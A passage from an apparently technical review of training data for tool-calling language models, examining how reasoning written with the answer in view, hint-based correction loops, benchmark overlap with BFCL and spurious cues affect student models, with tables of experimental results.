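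SPROUT's agents, by contrast, often recited the hints they received in user messages. Such reasoning is awkward to train on, but readers can see from it where an idea came from. The usual ways of cleaning up training data remove this evidence. SPROUT's starting turns must not mention any outside guidance, and in their experiments, Shrestha and Tessier prompt the teacher for "independent reasoning" right after showing it the solution.

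Omitting the source of an idea is less serious than inventing evidence. If a starting turn looks up Rivermist's zip code because the tool requires one, that reason is valid even if a reviewer first thought of it, and anyone can check it against the schema. Rewriting can't supply a valid reason for a zip code copied from a hint, because the only true explanation is the hint itself, so the pipeline should discard that example. The pipeline can store the original hint for each example it keeps in a field hidden from the student, so that auditors can compare the stated reasons with the help the reasoner received.

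## How reasoning written with the answer in view affects a student model

Researchers were training models on reasoning written with the answer in view before anyone built correction loops for function calls. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, write its own training examples. GPT-J attempted each question with a chain of thought. The researchers trained it on only the chains that reached the right answer, then repeated the process. Progress eventually stopped because the model learned nothing from the questions it failed.

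For each failed question, they therefore put the correct answer in the prompt and asked the model for its reasoning again. If the new reasoning reached that answer, they added it to the training data with the answer removed from the prompt, as if the model had solved the question unaided. They called this rationalization.

They argued that for a hard question $x$ with answer $y$, the model rarely writes reasoning $r$ that reaches $y$ when it samples from $p(r\mid x)$, but does so far more often when it samples from $p(r\mid x,y)$, with the answer in view. They had also tried sampling at higher temperatures, but this made the trained models worse because more chains reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

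Rationalization sped up learning in arithmetic, where accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round of training. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it raised the final score from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the score barely changed (10.1% to 10.7%). However, rationalized examples covered only 0.5% of the GSM8K training problems, compared with 8.5% on CommonsenseQA, so the GSM8K result is weak evidence about whether such reasoning helps or harms.

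### An experiment that changed only the prompt

Rationalization in STaR added new questions to the training data along with a new kind of reasoning, so its results mix the two effects. To separate them, Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B reason about the same maths problems under two prompts. The answer-blind prompt contained only the problem. The answer-shown prompt also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They discarded every chain with a wrong final answer, which left 935 problems with a correct chain of each kind. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set by supervised fine-tuning, with identical settings, and tested both copies without showing them any answers.

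The table gives average scores over three training runs. For the two code tests, Lee and colleagues trained separate students on programming problems.

| Test | Answer-blind student | Answer-shown student | Penalty in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Minerva (university science) | 48.7% | 38.5% | 10.2 |
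| AIME 2024–2025 (harder competition maths) | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 68.3% | 58.8% | 9.5 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 72.8% | 63.6% | 9.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | 37.6% | 40.2% | −2.6 |
| MMLU, 2,000 questions (multiple choice) | 54.8% | 54.0% | 0.8 |

Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500. Training on its own answer-blind reasoning left that score unchanged, so almost the whole gap arose because training on answer-shown reasoning lowered the score. The penalty grew with difficulty, from zero on the easiest MATH-500 problems to about 20 points on the two hardest levels. AIME has only 60 problems, but the gap there was at least 26.7 points in every run.

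The answer-shown chains were also shorter, with a median of about 18,200 characters against 24,700 for the answer-blind chains. To test whether this caused the damage, Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind chain to the length of its answer-shown counterpart and kept the correct answer at the end. A student trained on the shortened chains scored 95.0%, so length was not the cause.

In the code experiment, the answer was a complete reference program, and the filter kept only solutions that passed their tests. The same control for length again left most of the gap (70.7% against 59.2% on MBPP+). The HumanEval+ result is less certain, at 1.6 standard errors.

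Students also lost accuracy when a different model had written the reasoning. Qwen3-8B lost 14.8 and 10.2 points on MATH-500 when it learned from chains written by models from two other families. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B lost 6.9 points on average when it learned from Qwen3-8B's chains, but its three runs ranged from a loss of 16.8 points to a gain of 0.2.

Qwen3-8B could solve all 935 problems in the main comparison unaided, so the answer-shown chains replaced existing good reasoning, whereas a correction loop adds reasoning for calls that the reasoner got wrong. The nearest test of such a loop is the STaR-style rescue described earlier, which lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 4.0 points, to 91.2%. But a model that already scores 95% has little to gain from extra problems, so this test was likely to show the harm from rescue more clearly than any benefit.

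### Stating the answer first

Lee and colleagues traced the damage to a visible habit. For a chain $c$, let $\mathrm{pos}(c)$ be the point at which the correct answer first appears, from 0 at the start of the reasoning to 1 at the end. The answer-first rate of a set of chains $C$ is the share that state the answer in the first fifth:

$$\mathrm{AFR}(C)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathbf 1[\mathrm{pos}(c)<0.2].$$

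The rate was 26.6% for the answer-blind chains and 47.4% for the answer-shown ones. The answer-blind rate isn't zero because a model can solve an easy problem quickly and spend the rest of its reasoning checking. The gap is wider in the first twentieth of the chain, where 41.9% of the answer-shown chains gave the answer, compared with 13.3% of the answer-blind ones.

Lee and colleagues explain the harm as a mismatch between two distributions. Answer-shown chains come from $P(c\mid q,a)$, where $q$ is the question and $a$ its answer, while the student has to write from $P(c\mid q)$. Knowing the answer wouldn't have to distort the reasoning if the model followed Bayes' rule, which gives

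$$P(c\mid q,a)=\frac{P(c\mid q)\,P(a\mid q,c)}{P(a\mid q)}.$$

This formula removes chains that miss the answer and keeps the relative proportions of the rest. A pipeline gets exactly this distribution by sampling unaided attempts and keeping the correct ones. But a model that sees the answer in its prompt writes the way people do when they justify a known conclusion, instead of applying Bayes' rule. If one in a thousand correct unaided chains opened with the answer, filtering would keep that proportion. Showing the model the answer could raise it to one in two, and a check of the final answer would pass both sets.

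*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) makes a related objection, that STaR is a biased approximation of this distribution and gives too little weight to hard questions when rationalization fails.

A chain that opens with the answer to a maths problem can teach much the same habit as one that contains a leaked zip code, because the student learns to give a number before working it out. On a new problem, that number will usually be wrong, and the student then has to justify it or start again.

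The trained students behaved much like this. With no answer in the prompt, the answer-shown student stated its own final answer early in 48.7% of its MATH-500 chains, compared with 36.5% for the answer-blind student. Among its wrong solutions, the rate was 74.2%. Its chains were also 29% longer on average, although it had trained on shorter ones. It failed to give any answer on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student. Even on problems where both gave an answer, it scored 9.5 points lower.

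The strongest evidence that the early statement causes the harm comes from deleting it. Lee and colleagues took the 438 answer-shown chains that gave the answer in the first fifth and removed the line where it first appeared, about 1.4% of a typical chain. A student trained on the edited chains scored 88.8%, compared with 64.2% for the unedited chains and 94.0% for answer-blind chains on the same problems. The deletion recovered 24.6 points of the 29.8-point gap, or 83%. The 64.2% was the lowest of three training runs, but using their average instead gives a recovery of about 80%.

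A model that has been given an answer might write that it needs to show why the given answer is right, which makes no sense to a student that was given nothing. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) describes this kind of contamination, with traces that mention what "the ground truth says". Removing such references can also remove useful doubt. A student trained on filtered data corrected itself 0.15 times per response, compared with 0.83 for the unfiltered student and 0.28 for their teacher. It also expressed about half as much uncertainty as the teacher. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) also reports a loss of expressed uncertainty in self-distillation.

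### Predicting the damage before training

The answer-first rate can also predict which models will write harmful chains. Lee and colleagues measured how much the rate rose when each of eight models saw the answer, then trained each model on its own chains.

| Model | Rise in answer-first rate (points) | Penalty on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 29.8 |
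| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 16.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 1.2 |

Each extra point in the answer-first rate went with roughly one extra point of lost accuracy. The correlation was 0.96, although with eight models its 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 0.99. Lee and colleagues fixed their predictions for four of the models before testing the trained students, and those predictions were off by 0.2 to 5.4 points.

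The analysis excludes a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, which had the largest rise (45.5 points). Both of its students scored under 5% after training, so the gap between them was not meaningful. The relation is therefore untested for models with a very strong answer-first habit.

### How much depends on the instruction

The answer-shown prompt did two things at once. It revealed the answer, and it asked for reasoning that arrives there. Lee and colleagues then kept the answer visible and changed only the request:

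| Prompt | Student's score on MATH-500 | Penalty in points |
|---|---|---|
| Answer shown, with a request to reach it | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Answer shown, with an instruction to derive it from scratch and state it only at the end | 90.7% | 4.3 |
| Answer shown, neutral wording ("final-check") | 93.7% | 1.3 |
| Answer shown, neutral wording ("out-of-band") | 94.3% | 0.7 |
| Answer not shown | 95.1% | – |

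So most of the harm comes from asking for reasoning that reaches the answer, and comparatively little comes from showing the answer. The derive-first instruction removed about 73% of the penalty, and the neutral prompts removed more than 90%. Anyone who has to expose some of the answer can therefore avoid much of the penalty just by rewording the prompt.

The neutral results may look slightly too good because Lee and colleagues trained those students with a memory-saving version of the recipe. One answer-blind student trained the same way scored 96.2%. Compared with that score, the neutral penalties would be 2.5 and 1.9 points, still far below 16.2.

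The answer-first rate explains only part of the improvement. Under the derive-first instruction, 36.0% of chains still stated the answer early, 9.4 points more than in chains written without the answer. The pattern across the eight models would suggest a penalty of about 9 points, twice the actual one. The instruction must have improved the reasoning in some way that the position of the answer doesn't capture.

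Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, had much less success with a similar instruction. They told a model to reason step by step but not to reveal the answer until the end. To see whether the answer still steered the reasoning, they measured how much it reduced the model's uncertainty about each next word:

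$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t=1}^{|R|}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot\mid Q,R_{<t})\big)-H\big(p(\cdot\mid Q,A,R_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $A$ the answer, $R$ the reasoning, and $H$ the uncertainty in the model's prediction. If a model gives `get_zipcode` and `buy_tickets` a probability of one half each, and including the answer in its input makes it certain of one of them, that word contributes one bit.

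The instruction made the reasoning share fewer words with the answer, but the answer's influence on each next word increased (from 47.5 to 52.5 on Peng and colleagues' scale). They compare this to people trying not to think of a white bear, because the model has to keep track of an answer to avoid revealing it. They did not observe this inside the model. The instruction also hardly helped the students. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B scored 35.0% with the instruction and 33.3% without it, and the larger Qwen3-32B did worse with it (52.5% against 56.7%).

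Differences in the training data help reconcile the two results. Lee and colleagues trained and tested on maths. Peng and colleagues trained on chat requests, where the "answer" was a whole written response, and then tested on maths that the data hardly covered. Better wording couldn't have made up for the missing maths. The instructions also differed in aim, since Lee and colleagues asked the writer to derive the answer afresh as well as to state it late. Asking the writer to work out the answer therefore has better support than only asking it to hide the answer.

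Peng and colleagues had more success with an outline. The model first listed abstract steps without values, such as "calculate the ratio", and then wrote its reasoning from the list. By all their measures, this reduced the answer's influence on the reasoning. Qwen3-8B's AIME score after training rose to 40.0%, or 44.2% when a specially trained model wrote the reasoning. Both are well below the 70.0% it scored before any of this training.

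### Replications and objections

Peng and colleagues had no answer-blind student in the comparison that showed a fall from 70.0% to 33.3%, so it does not cleanly replicate Lee and colleagues' result. Training on 100,000 chat requests could have damaged the model's maths by itself, and Peng and colleagues attribute part of the fall to this. A separate test on 16,000 requests included reasoning written without the answer. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended chat, the answer-shown student scored only 1.2 points lower with one teacher model and 2.4 points lower with another. This fits the idea that the harm is greatest where a single answer has to be derived.

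The finding of no penalty on multiple choice is less certain. Lee and colleagues gave multiple-choice tests to students trained on maths, but never trained a student on answer-shown reasoning about multiple-choice questions. The untrained Qwen3-8B also scored only 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond in their tests, compared with 58.1% in Peng and colleagues' tests, so the model may have reasoned little in Lee and colleagues' set-up. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the student trained on answer-shown reasoning lost 8.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, although the change to chat data could again explain the loss.

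*Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence in favour of rationalization. Its experiments used MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from supplied passages. Qwen3-8B solved 1,466 of 4,000 training questions at its first attempt, and STaR-style rationalization produced solutions to another 2,205. The student trained on both sets of solutions scored 51.0% on MuSiQue, compared with 42.6% for the student trained only on the unaided ones. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar benchmark that neither student had trained on, the scores were 61.3% and 52.1%.

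In this experiment, 60% of the training examples had reasoning written with the answer in view, a larger share than in Lee and colleagues' rescue test, yet the student improved. The most likely reason is that this student had more left to learn. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered 34.2% of the MuSiQue test questions correctly, so it could learn a lot from 2,205 extra questions. The passages probably helped too, because a model that has been shown the answer can still cite real sentences that support it.

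Even here, unaided reasoning from a stronger model was competitive. Li and colleagues also had Qwen3-14B answer the questions without seeing the answers, which gave usable reasoning for 2,477 of them. Students trained on this reasoning scored 53.9% to 56.8% on MuSiQue and 60.0% to 63.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, depending on which of three methods was used to choose among the chains. They matched or beat students trained on rationalizations, with a third fewer questions. A pipeline with access to a stronger model should therefore try it on the failed questions before showing any answers.

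Starting from the student's own attempt also helped. In Li and colleagues' full method, a stronger model revised the student's drafts and saw the correct answer only when the draft was wrong. The resulting student scored 68.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 48.3% when the stronger model wrote fresh reasoning without seeing the draft. A correction loop also starts from a failed attempt, so it should have a similar advantage. In HardGen, though, the attempt comes from a 30-billion-parameter reasoner rather than from the much smaller students, so the reasoning may suit them less well.

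Some methods train a separate model to reconstruct reasoning from known answers. *TraceForge* (2026) cites one such method, Trace Inversion. A student model can learn more from its reconstructed reasoning than from answers alone, and in some settings more than from the original reasoning. The results for code were weaker.

*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* gives the most direct support for partial hints. A tutor model with a reference solution followed the reasoning of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which HardGen uses as its reasoner, on maths problems. When the reasoner stalled, the tutor cut the text back to the last useful step and inserted a hint in the reasoner's style. The first hints named the next goal, and later ones became more specific if the reasoner kept failing. Even the strongest hints worked out only the step where the reasoner was stuck.

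A 4-billion-parameter student trained on these solutions scored 64.4% on AIME problems. Students trained on the same reasoner's unaided solutions scored 60.6%, or 59.9% when the data included only correct ones. The comparison with correct solutions isn't entirely fair, because that student had 768 examples and the hinted one had about 2,000. Almost two thirds of the accepted solutions contained a hint before filtering, yet they didn't cause damage on the scale that Lee and colleagues found.

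Unlike the answers in STaR, these hints stayed in the training text, so the text contained everything that had influenced the later steps. The student learned to generate similar hints for itself, and they appeared in 30.5% of its proof attempts. HardGen's student never receives the hints.

### What carries over to function calls

None of these experiments tested hints about function calls, so applying their results there is an inference. Writing reasoning with the answer in view is already common for agents. *SWE-AGILE* (2026) describes adding reasoning to successful runs of software agents after the fact, because collecting new runs is expensive. According to *CoT-Factory* (2026), which also reconstructs reasoning for recorded actions, reasoning that makes an action likely can still conflict with what the agent had observed. *UI-TARS* (2025), which presents a model that operates graphical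 interfaces, raises the concern that thoughts written with the correct action in view would only justify it. It therefore samples thoughts and actions without showing the correct action, and keeps the thoughts that led to it.

The harm from showing an answer probably depends on which part of the call it reveals. Choosing a tool from a list resembles multiple choice. If a user asks for a zip code and one tool is called `get_zipcode`, there is almost nothing to derive, and showing the choice should do little harm. The gain that Zelikman and colleagues found on CommonsenseQA is consistent with this, since it came from training on multiple-choice questions, which Lee and colleagues didn't test. But if the user has asked for air tickets, choosing `get_zipcode` requires noticing a missing input and working backwards, so this choice counts as planning.

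As with hints, the risk from an argument value depends on its source, and values from the user's message are again harmless. Lee and colleagues' results should apply almost directly to a budget converted from pounds to dollars, because it is a maths answer and a reasoner that already has the total can write a calculation to fit. The zip code 83214 is riskier still, because the reasoner has to look it up. A derive-first instruction might help, because the reasoner can follow it only by calling `get_zipcode`.

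Among function-calling tasks, multi-step plans are the most like maths and code. The student has to work out which calls are needed and in what order, but a reasoner that has seen the sequence can explain it without any search. The code experiment is the best comparison because a reference program, like a list of calls, is a long answer with interdependent parts. If the pattern in MATH-500 holds, the penalty will be small for single calls and grow as more calls depend on earlier ones, so it will be largest on the long tasks that correction loops are meant to rescue.

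The description of the advanced tool may therefore matter more than the verifier's hints, because it can affect even the chains that succeed on the first attempt. For the ticket request, HardGen's short description should be safer than FunReason-MT's, which reveals part of the plan.

The penalty from hints should be well below 16 points in most cases. A good hint reveals much less than the full answer, and the wording of HardGen's refinement prompt, which is about what went wrong, is closer to neutral than to a request to justify a known call. But a hint like "call `get_zipcode` first" effectively reveals which call the reasoner should reach. Pipeline builders could add a derive-first instruction to the refinement prompt, such as "Work out the call from the request, the schemas and the tool results, and use the feedback only to decide what to check again."

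All the student scores in this comparison come from supervised fine-tuning. RL doesn't use the corrected reasoning, so this harm should mostly affect pipelines that train directly on that reasoning.

Those pipelines can use Lee and colleagues' check before training anything. The reasoner would attempt a few hundred calls it already gets right, once with hints and descriptions and once without, and a program would record how early each chain states the tool and the argument values. If chains state them much earlier with the hints, that would be a reason to reword the hints or reveal less.

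## Testing what the trained model can do without hints

The most direct way to find out what a student has learned is to test it without hints, giving it only the request and the schemas. BFCL is such a test for FunReason-MT and HardGen, because it contains neither the verifier's hints nor the advanced tools' descriptions. Students from both pipelines improved a great deal on it, but it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the correction loop.

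### Scores before and after training

| Test | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardGen, multi-turn tasks (version 3) | 22.13 | 49.65 | 63.13 |
| FunReason-MT, multi-turn tasks (version 3) | 15.75 | 46.90 | 57.75 |
| FunReason-MT, web search (version 4) | 5.00 | 9.00 | 16.00 |
| FunReason-MT, memory (version 4) | 12.69 | 10.97 | 14.19 |

The two pipelines' scores aren't directly comparable because Xu and colleagues started from a different version of Qwen3-4B and added function-calling data from another pipeline, APIGen, to their own 17,000 multi-turn samples. Some of their gain may come from the APIGen data.

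The memory score fell only slightly after SFT because it averages three kinds of memory, and a gain in one offset most of the losses in the other two. The student's score rose from 14.84 to 31.61 with a running summary, but fell from 11.61 to 1.29 with a store of labelled entries and from 11.61 to zero with a store that the model searches by similarity. RL recovered little of these losses, raising the labelled-entry score to 5.81 and leaving the similarity-search score at zero. SFT also lowered the student's score on BFCL's non-live single requests by three points.

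Hao and colleagues give no version 4 scores for their 4-billion-parameter student. They tested Llama-3.1-8B instead. After RL on their data, its scores rose from 3.00 to 16.00 on web search and from 10.75 to 24.84 on memory.

### Why the student can beat its generator

HardGen's reasoner, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, scores 30.00 on the multi-turn tasks. The student is about an eighth of its size but scores 63.13, and even the student's SFT version beats the reasoner by almost 20 points. Hao and colleagues credit this to how the parts of their pipeline, including the feedback loop, reinforce one another.

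But the student learned from the recorded calls, which the reasoner didn't have when it was tested. Those calls worked, regardless of how badly the reasoner might have done alone. Neither SFT on traces that match those calls nor RL that rewards matching them limits the student to what the reasoner could do unaided.

In experiments with SEAL, the method that gives models template hints during RL, Hu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B without hints. They used plain RL on 400 BFCL tasks, with only a reward of 0 or 1. The model's multi-turn score rose from 14.00 to 30.75, above the 25.25 of the untrained 14-billion-parameter model from the same family.

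BFCL is also an odd benchmark for comparing a small specialist with a large general model. In Hao and colleagues' results, GPT-5.2 scores 28.13 on the multi-turn tasks, while xLAM-2-3b-fc-r, a 3-billion-parameter model built for function calling, scores 58.38. So a small model can easily beat the 30-billion-parameter reasoner without HardGen's loop, and much of a model's score probably reflects practice with this kind of task.

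The student's lead over the reasoner also varies by category. It is 25 points on the base category (68.5 against 43.5) and 54 points on tasks with a missing function (64.5 against 10.5). The missing-function category is one of the two where Liu and Han found that the official scorer skips the turn on which the model should ask for what is missing. Part of the student's lead there could therefore come from a greater tendency to act.

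### The missing comparison

To attribute a student's improvement to the hints, someone would have to train one student on data from the full loop and another on data from the same loop without the verifier's feedback. Neither paper reports this comparison for its students. Xu and colleagues report no experiments that remove part of their pipeline.

Hao and colleagues report several tests, including those of hard queries and different generators, and one in which GPT-4o judged whether advanced tools made the queries harder. Only the comparison whose caption is ambiguous tests feedback. Even if its figures come from trained models, those models are the three large generators, not the 4-billion-parameter student.

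The paper compares HardGen's data with data from three other pipelines by training Qwen2.5-7B on each with SFT. The model scored 40.75 on the multi-turn tasks with HardGen's data, against 27.57 with the best of the other three. This is good evidence for the pipeline as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the hints, because the pipelines also differ in their tools, their requests and how they choose both.

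The best students learned by RL, so the hints can have affected them only by changing which requests stayed in the data. A developer could easily test this by training one student by RL on all the requests and another on an equal number that the loop kept. If the second did no better, the loop would have added nothing to the RL result.

### Familiar tools in the test

The training data and BFCL share more than a zip code. The BFCL tasks that Hu and colleagues print in full can be set beside the sample traces from HardGen and FunReason-MT:

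| Detail | Sample training traces | BFCL tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Towns | Rivermist and Stonebrook | Rivermist and Stonebrook |
| Searching for files | `find(path=".")`, which returns `matches` | `find(path=".", name=...)`, which returns `matches` |
| Changing folder | `cd(folder="data")`, which returns `current_working_directory` | `cd(folder="archives")`, which returns `current_working_directory` |
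| Limits on paths | `cat` and `tail` work only in the current folder | `mv` takes a name as its destination, not a path |

The file tools in the sample traces almost certainly come from BFCL's simulated file system or a close copy of it. Ordinary file systems also have commands called `find` and `cd`, but the argument names and output names match too, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

The contents differ, though. The files in the training traces have random-looking names such as `dqyiu_68828.json`, while those in the BFCL tasks have names such as `report_draft.txt`. It looks as if the pipelines filled an existing environment with new files and wrote new requests about them. That would be much less serious than training on the test questions.

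We don't know how much of the training data comes from such tools. HardGen uses 2,095 tools, and its largest categories are finance and data, so the shared tools could be a small part. Neither paper reports a search for overlap. Both describe version 4 as the held-out benchmark, which suggests that the researchers didn't consider version 3 held out. Xu and colleagues have released their training data, so anyone could search it for the names of BFCL's functions and count the matches.

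Even a modest overlap could raise scores. In one of the printed BFCL tasks, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B tries to move a file to `archives/temp_notes.txt`. The tool returns an error saying that a path isn't allowed there, and the model later repeats the call. A student that had practised in this file system would have learned to avoid that call. It would score the same as a student that had learned to read error messages, and only a test with unfamiliar tools could distinguish the two.

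### Hints in training, none in the test

SEAL's results come closest to a controlled test of hints that don't reveal the answer. Hu and colleagues added the hints during RL and removed them all for the test. BFCL's 800 multi-turn items are 200 scenarios in four variants each. They trained the student on half of the scenarios and tested it on the other half, so it had seen the tools in training but not the test scenarios.

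They also ran Environment Tuning, an earlier method, on the same data. It trains in stages of increasing difficulty, adds handwritten explanations to error messages, and rewards progress on each turn. The last stage removes the explanations.

| Model | Untrained | Plain RL | Environment Tuning | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.75 | 9.25 | 11.50 | 14.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.00 | 30.75 | 37.00 | 40.25 |
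| ToolACE-2 (8 billion parameters) | 32.00 | 38.50 | 43.25 | 46.75 |

SEAL also changes how much the student learns from each attempt. It multiplies an attempt's RL score by a weight between 0.5 and 2, which depends on the errors that a program found in it. The 9.5 points that SEAL adds to plain RL for Qwen2.5-7B therefore can't all go to the hints. To separate the two parts, Hu and colleagues trained the same model in four ways, all with the annotated schemas:

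| Hints | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Uniform | 34.75 |
| Chosen from recent failures | Uniform | 34.50 |
| Fixed | By type of error | 35.50 |
| Chosen from recent failures | By type of error | 40.25 |

The first of these runs already beats plain RL by 4 points, so help that never adapts may do some good. (It also weights every failed attempt 1.5 times as heavily as a success, which could contribute.) Choosing the hints from recent failures lowered the score by 0.25 points when used alone. The weights alone raised it by 0.75, and the two together raised it by 5.50. The part that appears only in combination is

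$$40.25-34.50-35.50+34.75=5.00\text{ points}.$$

Hu and colleagues suggest this happens because hints can turn a group of attempts that would all have failed into a mix of failures and successes, so the weights can have an effect. That's plausible, but a mixed group is also useful to RL with uniform weights, so better hints should have helped at least a little when used alone.

Chance is a serious alternative. Each condition had one training run and 400 test items, which gives a score near 40% a standard error of

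$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times0.6}{400}}\approx 2.4\text{ points}.$$

The 5.00-point effect combines four such scores, so its standard error is about 4.8 points if the scores are independent, which is nearly as large as the effect. An effect this large from the adaptive hints would also be surprising, because they appeared in only 4.6% of the training attempts in a separate and slightly different run.

The advantage over plain RL is more secure. For Qwen2.5-7B, SEAL leads by 9.5 points, or 2.8 standard errors. The true standard error could be up to twice as large, because a model that fails one variant of a scenario will often fail the others. Still, SEAL beat plain RL for all three models in all four categories. It also beat Environment Tuning for all three models, but that lead is too small to confirm with one run (3.25 points for Qwen2.5-7B, or about one standard error).

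SEAL's results support adding safe help during training, but they can't show whether safe hints produce a better student than leaky ones, because none of the runs used hints that revealed the answer.

### How much carries over to other tools

Hu and colleagues also tested the trained models on tools they had never used. On web search and memory in version 4 of BFCL, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.17 untrained, 10.26 after plain RL and 12.71 after SEAL. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, the averages were 16.11, 17.19 and 20.79. Most of SEAL's lead on τ²-bench came from the retail tasks, where it scored 26.32 against 19.30 for plain RL. These percentages are consistent with 114 retail tasks, which would make the difference eight tasks.

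All three projects report much smaller gains outside the multi-turn tasks:

| Student after RL | Multi-turn tasks (version 3) | Web search and memory (version 4) |
|---|---|---|
| FunReason-MT, Qwen3-4B | 15.75 → 57.75 | 8.85 → 15.10 |
| HardGen, Llama-3.1-8B | 11.12 → 53.10 | 6.88 → 20.42 |
| SEAL, Qwen2.5-7B | 14.00 → 40.25 | 9.17 → 12.71 |

The table shows that some of the skill carries over, but also that a gain of 40 points on the multi-turn tasks doesn't predict how well a student will do with new tools. It doesn't measure what fraction of the skill is general, because points on different benchmarks aren't comparable and web search needs abilities that none of these projects trained. HardGen's student has the largest gain on version 4, but it also had the most training data, and the three projects used different models.

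### Recovering from real tool errors

After deployment, the student has no verifier, but tools still return errors. A useful test without hints therefore separately measures how often the student's first call is right and how often it recovers after an error.

In *ToolReflection*, Polyakov, Alimova and colleagues (2025) did this with a small test set. They first collected errors from a model's own tool calls. Each training example contained the wrong call, the feedback that followed it and the correct call. They then tested student models on 89 queries for five real tools that weren't in the training data, such as a unit converter and a flight schedule, and allowed three attempts per query. In the harder version of the test, the prompt didn't show how to use the tools.

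| Training data | Right on the first attempt | Right within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Without corrections | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| With corrections | 44.9% | 62.9% |
| Corrections in a second round of training | 33.6% | 57.3% |

Training on corrections mostly taught the student to recover from errors. The student never recovered from an error unless its training data included corrections. When it did, the student recovered often, but it got only four more of the 89 queries right on the first attempt. Adding the corrections in a separate training round made first attempts worse. In the easier version, where the prompt included usage examples, training on corrections together with the other data made no difference (72.9% with or without them).

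HardGen's students train only on correct histories, so their training includes no examples of recovering from a mistake. Neither the HardGen paper nor the FunReason-MT paper reports how well its students recover from their own mistakes.

Tools don't return an error for every wrong call, as the invented zip code showed. In one of Polyakov and colleagues' tests, a model requested the coordinates of the Rue de l'Église in Paris but left out the city. The tool returned a street of that name in another town, so the model got no error message to prompt a correction.

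Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) report similar gains from a larger project with weaker controls. Their paper, *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models via Meta-Verification and Reflection Learning*, describes Tool-MVR, a model trained on 11,765 checked tool-use examples and 3,625 corrections. To make the corrections, they took a correct sequence of calls, had a model try one step several times and kept its failures. GPT-4 then wrote a reflection that led from the tool's feedback to the correct call. The wrong call and the feedback stayed in the student's prompt, so the reflection refers only to things the student can see.

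Tool-MVR corrected 58.9% of the errors in a test of 910 cases, while ToolLLM, an earlier model, corrected 9.1%. The two models differ in all their training data, so the gap can't be attributed to the corrections in Tool-MVR's data alone. GPT-4 inserted the errors in the test, and a model may find its own mistakes harder to notice because whatever caused them is still present.

Ma and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison on another benchmark, StableToolBench, by leaving out only the corrections. With Qwen2.5-7B, the corrections raised the share of completed tasks from 76.2% to 83.8%, and from 75.3% to 86.7% on tasks with unseen tools. With Llama-3.1-8B, they raised the overall share only from 78.8% to 80.5%, a difference that could be due to chance with 765 tasks.

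### Cues that the student learned instead

A student can also learn to make correct calls based on an irrelevant feature of the request. If every training request that needs a lookup shares such a feature, the student may learn to make lookups whenever that feature appears.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, tested this by planting such features. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by RL on 500 factual questions, which call for web search, and 500 maths problems, which call for running Python code. In each training run, they added a cue to all the questions of one kind. One cue was a label, `WEB_INDEX_742`, in front of every factual question. They then gave the trained model maths problems with and without the cue, and measured

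$$\Delta=P(\text{search}\mid\text{problem with cue})-P(\text{search}\mid\text{problem without cue}).$$

A model that searches only when it needs to should have a difference near zero, since a maths problem doesn't need a web search either way.

| Cue in front of or after the factual questions | Harder maths (DeepMath) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| The label `WEB_INDEX_742` | +19.9 points | +39.2 points |
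| The label `REFERENCE` | +7.7 | +20.1 |
| An instruction on how to mark the answer | +21.7 | +9.5 |

When Yang and colleagues marked the maths problems with signs of Python code, the trained model barely increased its use of Python on marked factual questions. They point out that the model had learned the factual task but not the maths task. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on the factual questions but stayed flat on the maths problems. A model that hasn't learned when a tool is useful hasn't formed a habit that it could associate with the cue.

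The cue's meaning and reliability also mattered. Putting the Python cues on the factual questions, which the model did learn, raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. The instruction on marking answers raised needless searches on the harder maths by 11.7 points when 80% of its appearances were with search questions, but not at all when 70% were. Each condition had one training run, so the exact threshold could easily differ in another run.

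A correction loop can create its own cues. One is a hint that stays in the student's prompt during RL. If the student sees "resolve the missing prerequisite" only on requests that need a lookup, it may look things up only when that sentence appears. The list of tools is a less obvious cue. If HardGen lists only the tools that the recorded trace used, a student can learn to call every tool on the list, which would always be right in training.

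Three changes to the ticket request would expose these habits:

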